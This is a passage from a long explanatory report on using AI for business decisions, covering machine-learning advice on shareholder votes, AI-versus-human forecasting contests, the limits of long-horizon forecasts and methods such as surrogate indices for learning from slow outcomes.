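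The program recommended rejecting 75% of the say-on-pay proposals, while shareholders passed 69% of them. Following its advice would have changed many results. But the return figures combine all topics, including director elections and climate reports, so they don't show that its advice on pay was good.

The program also has no information about what the pay plan contains. Its inputs are who sponsored the proposal, which of seven broad topics it belongs to, and facts about the company such as its size, debt and profitability. If one company proposed a sensible pay plan and a similar company proposed an absurd one, the program would give the same advice on both. It may have learned which companies benefit when shareholders reject a pay proposal, but it can't recommend what a board should offer instead.

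Say-on-pay votes are usually advisory, so a company can lose one and still keep its pay plan. If its share price rises after it loses the vote, investors may be expecting changes to the board or pressure from activist shareholders, as well as a better pay contract.

### From three days to long-term value

Results from close say-on-pay votes are good evidence about other close votes, but they may not apply more widely. Most proposals pass easily, and a company with a popular pay plan may be quite different from one whose shareholders are evenly split. Investors also don't know in advance which votes will be close. When Bakker and colleagues used a program to predict this, the extra return was still between 0.56 and 1.40 percentage points for votes near the pass mark, but it was not statistically significant across all votes within 20 points of the mark.

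A three-day return measures what investors expect, and they could be wrong about the effects of a pay plan that lasts five years. The program learns to predict investors' reactions, so it would learn their mistakes too.

Bakker and colleagues offer evidence that the gains last. From the closest votes, they selected those where the program predicted the largest difference between passing and failing. After 180 trading days, shares in companies whose votes matched its advice were 13 percentage points ahead of the others. This seems too large to be the effect of one vote. It is also a problem for the method, because the gap shouldn't have kept growing if investors had judged the votes correctly within three days, and if they hadn't, three-day returns were a poor measure to train the program on.

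According to company accounts, sales grew 5.9 percentage points faster in the year after a matching vote, and sales per employee grew 6.1 points faster. Profit margins also improved, but there was no significant change in investment or in the company's market value relative to its assets. The sales estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 point to 11 points. One year is also a short time to judge executive pay, since many share grants take three years or more to pay out.

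These results make it more plausible that the program has found a real pattern in contested votes, but they are weak evidence about long-term value and even weaker evidence about pay.

### Applying a rulebook

Lee and Souther asked the AI model Llama 3.3 to recommend votes on more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. They gave it ISS's published voting guidelines, the text of each proposal and management's reply. Its recommendations matched those of ISS about 74% of the time, according to their summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute.

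Bakker and colleagues' program is meant to find the vote that will raise the share price. Lee and Souther's model instead applies ISS's rules, so a high rate of agreement between the model and ISS would show that ISS follows its own rules, even if those rules are bad for companies.

The disagreements are harder to interpret, because the model may have misread a rule or ISS may have known something that wasn't in the documents. The rules also leave more room for judgment than they used to. In 2010, fewer than 15% of the guidelines that applied to these proposals called for a case-by-case decision, compared with nearly 45% in 2021.

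Lee and Souther looked for conflicts of interest because ISS also sells consulting services to companies. When a company had hired a governance consultant, ISS was more likely to oppose a shareholder proposal that the model supported. They can't tell whether this was due to improper influence or to useful information from the consultants, many of whom may not have worked for ISS.

They also report that the model's recommendations predicted shareholder support better than ISS's did. Some of this advantage could come from look-ahead bias, because Llama 3.3 was trained after these votes took place. The test covers only shareholder proposals, so the 74% figure doesn't apply to say-on-pay votes, which management puts forward.

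Lee and Souther describe their model as a benchmark for proxy advisors, not a replacement for them, and that seems the right use for it. An investor could have a person review the 26% of cases where the model and the advisors disagree, without assuming that either is correct.

### Simulated companies

Researchers can also compare pay plans by simulating them. Blanco-Fernández simulated a company that must make 12 linked decisions, with a chief executive and 30 employees in three departments. Department heads propose changes that would raise their own bonuses, and the chief executive adopts a change only if it seems likely to raise the chief executive's own pay. Blanco-Fernández ran each of 36 versions 1,500 times, for 100 periods per run. The periods could represent quarters.

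Companies did best when the chief executive looked only one period ahead. Without turnover among department heads, their final performance was between 0.91 and 0.97, where 1 is the best possible. When the chief executive looked 100 periods ahead, final performance was between 0.81 and 0.90, and the chief executive's pay also grew fastest relative to the department heads' pay.

This result doesn't refute the usual advice to reward executives for long-term results, because the simulation doesn't compare short-term and long-term pay plans. All the chief executives had the same plan, which paid 100 times as much for good performance in the last period as in the first, and they differed only in how far ahead they looked. Those who looked further had to guess what their employees would propose and learn. They probably rejected useful changes because of bad guesses, which suggests that a poor long-term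 forecast may be worse than none.

A simulation can replay the same company under different pay plans, which no real board can do. But its results depend on how the simulated people behave, and nobody has checked whether real executives respond to pay as the simulated ones do. Simulations are useful for finding ways a plan could go wrong, such as an executive delaying improvements to earn more from them later, but not yet for choosing a plan.

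### Measuring what a plan contains

AI could also help with the more basic task of working out what executives already have. In *The CEO Pay Problem Is Solvable with A.I*, Paula of FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, points out that the details are scattered across years of company filings. Paula suggests using AI to collect these details and calculate two figures that investors rarely see.

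Pay duration is the length of time over which an executive receives the pay. Suppose an executive gets $2 million now, $3 million in a year and $5 million in four years. One simple measure is the average wait, weighted by the amounts:

(2 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 5 × 4) / 10 = 2.3 years

Wealth at risk is the amount an executive could lose if markets fell. An executive who owns $40 million of the company's shares would lose $12 million if the share price fell by 30%. A new grant of $1 million might make little difference to that person's incentives, although it could matter a lot to someone who owned no shares.

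Paula's proposal is untested, but people can check each figure against the filings without waiting years for an outcome. That makes it a more dependable use of AI than asking it which plan is best. But the figures don't show what the duration should be. Blanco-Fernández's review suggests that longer-term incentives may improve long-term results but worsen short-term ones, and that shareholders and directors disagree about whether current plans are long enough.

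### Fairness and whose interests count

Even with a perfect causal model, someone would have to choose the objective, and a different objective could lead to different advice from the same data. Bakker and colleagues chose shareholder value, and they describe their recommendations as a benchmark for investors who may also care about other things.

Suppose a bonus plan would lead a chief executive to close a factory, which would add $300 million to the company's value and eliminate 2,000 jobs. A good model could estimate both effects, but it couldn't determine whether a $300 million gain for shareholders justifies the loss of 2,000 jobs. Directors, employees and the public may disagree about that even if they all accept the forecast.

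People also care whether pay is fair, regardless of its effects. At large American companies, chief executives earned about 40 times as much as the average worker in 1980 and 335 times as much in 2015, according to figures Blanco-Fernández cites. Some people might object to that gap even if it made companies slightly more valuable. Others might think an executive who met every agreed target should be paid in full, even if the company would have done as well without the plan. The Delaware Supreme Court gave some weight to a concern like this when it restored Musk's options.

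## What the general record of AI and human forecasters says about questions years ahead

Most forecasting contests between AI and people cover general events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates or how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, rather than startups or pay plans. On these questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. But nearly all the questions so far were resolved within a few months, so an investor who wants a forecast for 2031 has to judge how much of that accuracy would carry over to questions years ahead.

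### Two contests between AI and people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that regularly adds questions about future events and scores the forecasts once the answers are known. A computer generates half of each round's questions from public data, such as share prices and interest rates. The other half come from prediction markets and similar websites. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 suggests a 70% chance.

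In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. AI had matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on the market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

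Systems that are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters may still differ from them in accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so its overall result gives almost no evidence of a difference. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15, so a real difference is more plausible.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions over the same period, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast. These are the bot team's average scores against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

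| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

The scores are logarithmic, so a score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. A score of −0.26 would mean 59.8% instead of 60%.

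*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so chance alone would usually produce a larger one. The interval in the last row is derived from that p-value and shows that either team could really be several points better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in the spring.

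The human forecasts in these contests also mix human and AI work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, notes that professional forecasters use language models.

### Is the human benchmark out of date?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, while AI developers have kept submitting better systems. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals.

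ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty to help correct for the different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

The complaint is fair, but FutureEval mostly addresses it, because its professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same months. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's reports that professionals were ahead "by a large margin", but that margin has almost disappeared in the spring and summer results Metaculus has published since. Superforecasters might still do better than AI after discussing a question together, but combining separate forecasts into a team forecast doesn't test this.

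### Beating a price that everyone can see

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price along with each market question, so a system can score well by copying the price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites ForecastBench's finding that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price for 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

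Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying is worth. ForecastBench reports scores as

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. After adjusting for difficulty, the scores on market questions in August 2026 were roughly:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
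| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models would have done better by repeating the price they were given. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Tested on their own, their leads over the price have p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system for its high score, partly on the same questions, so its p-value is probably too low.

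In business forecasting, a private startup or a proposed pay plan has no market price for a model to copy. Without prices, the basic models did hardly better than answering 50% every time. They also had no access to news, so the best systems would surely do better, but the best systems' scores on market questions don't show by how much.

Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based forecasts. An investor in listed companies couldn't make money from forecasts that only follow the share price.

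### How far ahead the questions look

ForecastBench includes questions with horizons from one week to ten years, but Good Judgment notes that the questions scored so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 200 of the data questions, each with eight dates for checking the answer, but only the first three dates, at 7, 30 and 90 days, had arrived. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, so their forecasts are less than two and a half years old. In FutureEval's spring season, the answers to all the questions became known between January and May.

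A forecaster using the same method can do well on three-month questions and badly on five-year ones. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of being bought each month, and one forecaster correctly estimates 2% while another estimates 1%. Over three months, their forecasts are 6% and 3%, and the second forecaster's mistake adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score. Over five years, their forecasts are 70% and 45%, and the same mistake adds 0.06. It would typically take about 1,000 separate three-month questions to tell these two forecasters apart, but only about 50 five-year ones.

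Some habits of good short-term forecasters, such as looking up base rates and avoiding overconfidence, should also help over longer periods. Following the news closely should help less. Current news is very useful for forecasting Tesla's deliveries this quarter, but of little use for forecasting its deliveries in 2031.

Few studies have measured AI accuracy by horizon, and it remains unclear how quickly accuracy declines. Lee and colleagues, who test models on a simulated strategy game, found that the average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. At 210 turns, the models did slightly worse on average than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Their errors on questions about quantities grew almost fivefold. A game turn doesn't correspond to any number of months in business, but the result shows that models can keep giving confident answers after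 their information has stopped being useful.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that some language models forecast real events better than the market price when the outcome was further away. The market was better close to the outcome because it reacted faster to news. This is mildly encouraging for long-term forecasts, since fast reactions don't help with a question about 2031. But the study grouped forecasts into periods as short as the last three hours, so it is weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

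Prediction markets have their own trouble with long horizons. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measured how far prices should move away from 50% to match what happened:

log-odds of the event = slope × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A slope of 1 means the prices need no correction. The average slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. With a slope of 1.32, events priced at 70% happen about 75% of the time.

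One likely reason is that traders don't want to tie up their money. A contract that costs 90 cents and will certainly pay $1 in five years earns only 2.1% a year, unless the market also pays interest. Even a trader who was sure of the outcome might not buy the contract and push its price up.

Crowds can look accurate overall despite such errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, with horizons from hours to years, in which events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied. But *Study from Tel Aviv University* (Belizovsky, 2026) reports that the probabilities were too high for technology and military conflicts and too low for elections. Crowd forecasts that a company uses to choose a research direction are therefore likely to be somewhat too hopeful.

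Forecasters can also agree about the distant future and still be wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The first estimated a 7% chance, the second 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. The first system took five minutes and cost $8, far less than a team of people would cost. All three forecasts probably relied on similar facts, such as the long failure to develop a vaccine for colds, so they could easily all be wrong.

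### What people have managed over years and decades

People have made long-range forecasts for much longer than AI has, but few of those forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Luke Muehlhauser, found that many were too vague to judge. If a consultant wrote in 2006 that hydrogen would "play a major role" in transport within 20 years, for example, nobody could now say whether that was right. Other forecasts in the review were precise, but the facts needed to check them were hard to find. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with.

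*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used better data. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the probability of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, such as countries acquiring nuclear weapons or borders changing. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On topics where expertise hadn't helped at shorter range, accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts extended further ahead.

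This suggests that short-range tests provide some information about long-range skill. If specialists can't beat generalists at forecasting an industry one year ahead, there is little reason to trust them more than generalists ten years ahead. But the researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance. The cost of solar panels may change slowly, but a new startup's prospects probably don't.

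A more recent test covers horizons of up to three years. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters, despite their proven record on shorter questions, were only about as accurate overall as the experts. So an AI system that matches superforecasters at three months wouldn't necessarily beat an industry expert at three years.

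### Forecasts inside companies

For *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied internal markets where employees of Google, Ford and a large, unnamed materials company bet on the future. There were good reasons to expect these markets to fail, since they had few traders and small rewards, and employees might have wanted to make their own projects look promising.

The markets nonetheless did better than the companies' experts, with average squared errors up to 25% lower. Google's markets were too optimistic, but such biases generally shrank as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones left. Most questions, such as how many cars Ford would sell, had answers within weeks or months, so traders could learn from their mistakes in a way they couldn't in a market on sales in 2036.

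Managers' forecasts tend to be too confident. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) draws on more than 13,000 forecasts of stock-market returns that financial executives made over ten years. Each executive gave a range that was supposed to contain the next year's return 80% of the time, but the return fell within the range only 36% of the time. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects.

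Managers can be overconfident without being too optimistic. In *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (2022), Barrero found that American managers' forecasts of their own sales growth over the next year were about right on average. But the managers underestimated how far off their forecasts might be, and they expected recent good or bad results to continue more than those results did. A board planning five years ahead could accept a manager's central forecast and still be badly unprepared. The language models that Vivalt tested on economic experiments gave much more realistic ranges, though forecasting an experiment is a different task from forecasting a company.

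### What trading profits would show

Several AI forecasting companies say they already make money from their forecasts. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, whose bets cancel out general rises and falls in share prices. Alexander believes them, but these are the founders' own accounts, and founders whose systems lost money have little reason to tell anyone.

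If the Kalshi claim is true, the money grew almost fivefold every month, which luck alone is unlikely to explain. Growth that fast is possible only if bets pay off quickly and the winnings go into new ones. The profit would therefore be strong evidence of skill at forecasting days or weeks ahead, but almost no evidence of skill at forecasting years ahead. It wouldn't require better judgment than the best people have, because an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for obvious mistakes. The founder also told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the result, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

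The stock-market claim is more relevant to long-term forecasting, but luck could explain it more easily. If a market-neutral portfolio typically swings by 15% a year and its owner has no skill, it would gain 25% or more in about one year out of 20. If 40 companies each ran such a portfolio for a year, about two would gain that much.

Real skill at picking shares could also come from either short-term or long-term forecasts. A share price can rise this month because the next earnings report will be good, or because investors have begun to see that a company will dominate its industry in 2032. Trading profits alone don't show which of these an AI forecast. To show that an AI can forecast the second kind of event, an investment firm would have to publish the AI's long-term forecasts when it buys the shares, then score them against the companies' results years later.

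## Learning when the answers take years to arrive

An investment firm that records ten-year forecasts today will find out in 2036 how good they were, after making many more decisions without that feedback. People and models both have few outcomes to learn from, those outcomes come late, and conditions may change before anyone can use the lessons.

### How many investments it takes

The average venture capital firm looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four, according to a survey of almost 900 investors summarised in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019). If 5.6% of its investments become giants, the same share as among the top firms' early picks, it will back one about every four or five years.

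Suppose one investor has a true hit rate of 7.4%, GPT-4o's corrected figure, and another has 5.6%. After 20 years and 80 investments each, the weaker investor will have backed at least as many giants as the stronger one nearly 40% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of investments needed on each side to tell two hit rates, p and q, apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

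The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the two sides are equally good (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Comparing other rates with 5.6% gives:

| Hit rate to compare with 5.6% | Investments on each side | Years at 25 a year on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | About 2,900 | 118 |
| 11.2% | About 380 | 15 |
| 21% | About 70 | 3 |

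These figures leave out the wait of eight years or more for the last results. The bottom row is also less manageable than it looks, because 21% was the corrected figure for DeepSeek-V3, which picked only about 3 startups in 1,000. To make 70 picks, it would have to screen about 24,000 startups, more than the average firm sees in a century.

Gompers and Gornall report in the full survey article that a venture fund typically lasts ten years, with up to three years of extensions. Big outcomes often take that long too, so a fund may be closing by the time its partners know which early judgments were right.

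Investors may not learn much from explaining their results either. In the survey, 96% named the team as a factor in their successes and 92% named it as a factor in their failures. Both answers could be true, but an investor who judges a team good only after the company succeeds hasn't learned how to recognise a good team in advance.

By the time the results arrive, they reflect conditions from years earlier. The newest startups with an eight-year record began in 2018, when they had to hire people for much of the programming that AI now does. Training a model on thousands of these companies helps with the shortage of cases, but they all went through the same few years of interest rates, share prices and technology, so the data cover only about one decade of business conditions.

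### The startups a fund turned down

A firm that looks at 200 startups and funds four usually has detailed results for only those four. This is called the selective labels problem, and banks and courts have it too. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains someone cannot find out what that person would have done if released.

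Suppose 300 solo founders apply to a fund. It accepts only the 20 who are most impressive in person, and two of them (10%) succeed. Of the 280 it rejects, three would have succeeded with its money. The true success rate for all 300 is therefore 1.7%, but a model trained on the fund's records will estimate 10% for solo founders. If nobody recorded how impressive the founders were, the model can't correct this error.

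Better notes on past decisions may not be enough to correct for the missing outcomes of refused cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the data includes everything that influenced the decision. These corrections give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble the refused ones. If a fund refuses every company of a certain kind, it has no similar accepted cases to weight.

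They suggest using experts' consistent decisions to fill some of the gaps. This makes sense where experts who agree are usually right. In venture capital, it could teach a model mistakes that investors share, such as the preference for elite graduates that Lyonnet and Stern found in France.

There are at least three ways to get the missing outcomes:

- Use administrative data, such as the French tax records in Lyonnet and Stern's study. The records show how refused companies did without the fund's money, so they understate what those companies could have done with it. They also rarely show what an investor would have earned.
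- Follow up the refused companies. This is cheap for giants, because a $500 million sale makes the news, but a fund has to go looking for the companies that quietly closed or made a modest profit.
- Fund a few refused companies at random. This is the only one of the three that shows directly what the fund's money would have done. But if a fund gives two places a year to a lottery and 1.9% of such companies become giants, it will wait 26 years on average for the first one. A lottery is much more useful for learning about common outcomes, such as survival.

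Another investor may also have funded a company that the first one refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea for cases assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, such as defendants assigned to judges. Researchers can then use a lenient judge's decisions to learn something about the people a strict judge would detain. Startups don't reach investors at random. In Gornall's survey, over 30% of deals came through professional networks and 20% through other investors, so two funds may see quite different companies.

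### Early results as a substitute for final ones

Doctors testing a cancer drug often measure tumours instead of waiting years to see who survives. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early result that stands in for the final one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction of the final outcome:

index = average final outcome of past cases with the same early results and background

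estimated long-term effect = average index with the action − average index without it

They tried this on a Californian job programme from the 1980s that had assigned people at random. Over nine years, the programme raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set Riverside's long-term results aside, learned from three other places how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment, and then estimated Riverside's nine-year effect from its early results:

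| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Estimate from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was nearly right about the long-term effect, while someone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated it by over 80%. But the index was far too low after one quarter, and nobody could have known in advance that six would be enough. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of surrogates that have worked before.

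The method assumes that the people or companies with and without the action are comparable, that the early results capture all of the action's long-term effect, and that early and final results are related in the new cases as they were in the old ones.

In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, David McKenzie, who co-wrote the Nigerian study, shows how the second assumption can fail. Suppose a wage subsidy gets some young women in Jordan into work at 23. Women who work at 23 usually still work at 30, so the index predicts a lasting gain. But that pattern comes from women who would have worked anyway, and those who took jobs because of the subsidy may stop when it ends.

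Forecasts about executive pay could go wrong in the same way. Companies with high profits this year usually have high profits later, but a bonus for this year's profit might lead a chief executive to cut research. The index would then forecast a long-term gain from the bonus, even though cutting research would harm the company in the long term.

Online companies have the most experience with surrogates, because the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from such companies. The experts agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and long run. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

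The exceptions include changes to quality and pricing. When Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for finding good surrogates. A company board has no past experiments on pay plans from which to learn good surrogates.

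How a company uses early data also matters. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate effects on a business's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by the index also worked, but choosing by revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the business's existing approach.

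For startups, the link between early and final results is much less certain. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) ranks the 196 startups in one Y Combinator group by a score for early progress after about three months. A simple forecast based on how often each startup was mentioned in Google results before the application deadline found 14 of the top 20, about seven times as many as random selection would be expected to find.

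This result is less impressive than it sounds because the test partly used Google mentions to predict later Google mentions. Only 11 startups had published figures such as revenue or users. The others were scored only on their later number of Google mentions, and they made up at least 8 of the 14 correct picks. The forecast found 6 of the 11 startups with business figures, while picking at random would find about one. But Benhenda chose the weights in the score by judgment, and nobody has yet checked whether high scorers become successful companies.

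### Using unfinished cases and other firms' cases

A startup founded four years ago does not yet have an eight-year outcome. A survival model can still learn from it by using only the years for which there is data on each company.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 startups from 2022 have become giants within four years. Of another 1,000 from 2018, 4 became giants in their first four years and 15 of the remaining 996 (1.5%) did so in the next four. The estimated eight-year chance for the 2022 group is

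1 − (0.995 × 0.985) ≈ 2.0%

Counting all the unfinished cases as failures would give 0.5%. The larger estimate assumes that the 2022 startups will do as well in years five to eight as the 2018 startups did, which they won't if the market for new share listings closes. The method also assumes that companies don't drop out of the data because they are doing badly. A startup that stops answering emails may look unfinished when it has failed.

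Firms could also pool their records. Telling 7.4% from 5.6% takes about 5,900 investments in total, which 300 average firms would make in five years. The firms would have to define success the same way and remove duplicates, since several firms often invest in one startup. Pooling also assumes a lesson from one firm's startups applies to another's, which is doubtful if one firm funds software and the other funds hospital equipment. The firms with the best records would have the least reason to share them.

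### Learning from 50 examples

A language model has already learned a lot about business from its training text, so it may need fewer examples than a model trained from scratch. *Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models* (Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 4,034 American startups founded from 2013 to 2015. For each startup, the system found the 25 most similar successes and the 25 most similar failures, and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash with their outcomes.

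| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini with no examples | 65.2% |
| Gemini with 50 random examples | 70.2% |
| Gemini with 50 similar examples | 71.3% |
| Traditional formula trained on the same 50 similar examples | 63.2% |

The system chose its 50 similar examples from about 3,200 startups with known outcomes, far more than an ordinary fund has. Random examples worked almost as well, and that result is a better guide to what a fund with only 50 cases could expect. But a fund's own cases aren't a random sample, because the fund chose them.

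The larger problem is that the examples came from the same years as the startups being predicted. A startup counted as a success if it was sold, listed its shares or raised any new money between 2016 and 2020. The forecasts were supposedly made at the end of 2015, but the examples showed which kinds of company would succeed over the next five years. An investor at that time would have needed older examples. Gemini's training data could also have described some of the outcomes, although the researchers removed company names. The study is good evidence that a language model can learn from few cases, but an investor would still have to wait years for the outcomes of those cases.

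### Training on questions with quick answers

Developers can give a model many more outcomes to learn from by training it on questions about events that finish within weeks or months. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes one method, in which the model makes four separate forecasts of the same event. Once the outcome is known, each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and training makes the reasoning behind the higher-scoring forecasts more likely.

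Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, with an average of −0.81. Training favours the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% forecasts because they scored above average. But the 80% forecast may have been overconfident and scored well by luck, so the model needs thousands of events before training reliably favours good reasoning.

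News provides plenty of training questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates them from daily articles. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a set of 52,183 such questions with answers dated between August 2025 and February 2026, each paired with evidence from more than 30 days before the answer.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on over 2,100 finished questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and let it search for evidence. Training brought its probabilities 30% to 40% closer to how often events happened and cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. The model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. That gap is tiny for a test of 265 questions, but matching a much more expensive model is still a good result.

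This training helps with ten-year forecasts only if the skills carry over. Some habits could even do harm, such as predicting that little will change, which is often a good forecast for the next month but a poor one for the next decade. Developers could check now whether the skills carry over by training a model only on one-month questions and testing it on one-year questions. If most of the improvement disappears at one year, there would be little reason to expect it at ten.

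### Practising in simulated businesses

A simulated company can go through ten years in minutes, so a model could practise on thousands of them. The right answers are available at once, as in the strategy game that researchers replayed to measure causal effects, but they depend on rules that someone wrote. Csaszar and colleagues make this objection to a 2026 study by Allen and McDonald, who tested AI strategy in a business simulation. Choices that score well in the simulation may not work as well with real customers.

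Simulations are more useful for testing a learning method. A researcher could create 10,000 imaginary startups with known chances of success, hide the outcomes of those an imaginary fund rejects, and see whether a proposed correction recovers the true chances. A correction that fails this test shouldn't be trusted with real startups, though passing wouldn't prove that it works on them.

Chen and colleagues suggest a simulation that relies less on invented rules. It would present real startups from the past one at a time, and the model would have to invest from a limited budget. This would use real outcomes to test whether the model can decide when to spend and when to wait.

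### What a ten-year programme should record

None of these methods can recover a forecast that nobody wrote down. A credible ten-year programme would keep the following for every decision:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | A locked copy of everything the forecaster saw, including web pages and accounts, with the exact model version and prompt |
| Probabilities | Separate forecasts from each person and model for one, three, five and ten years ahead, made before any discussion, plus a simple base rate for comparison |
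| Rejected options | The same information for startups the fund refused, research projects the company dropped and pay plans the board turned down |
| Reasons | A few sentences on why the forecaster chose that probability, and which early result would change it |
| Outcomes | A rule fixed at the start for what counts as success, on which date and according to which source, including what happens if the company merges or its data disappears |
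| Chance | Which decisions a lottery made, and the odds each option had |

For example, an investor might record in March 2027 that a startup has a 30% chance of having 50 paying customers by March 2028, and a 4% chance of being sold or going public at a value over $500 million by March 2035. The investor might also record the reason, such as that hospitals have tried the product and asked for more. If the company fails, the investor can check whether the hospitals stopped buying or something else went wrong.

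Recording the refused startups too provides far more evidence. In two years, an average firm that records only its investments will have eight cases and probably no giants. If ten firms record every startup they consider, and no two consider the same one, they will have 4,000 cases. At the usual rate of 1.9%, about 76 of those will be giants eight years later, when the ten-year programme ends.

This would still be too few to tell a 7.4% hit rate from a 5.6% one, but enough to show whether a model ranks future giants well above other startups. The outcomes of the one-year and three-year forecasts would also be known long before then. Comparing them with the final results would show which early signs are reliable, so the next programme might not have to wait as long.

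## What happens when investors and boards act on the forecasts

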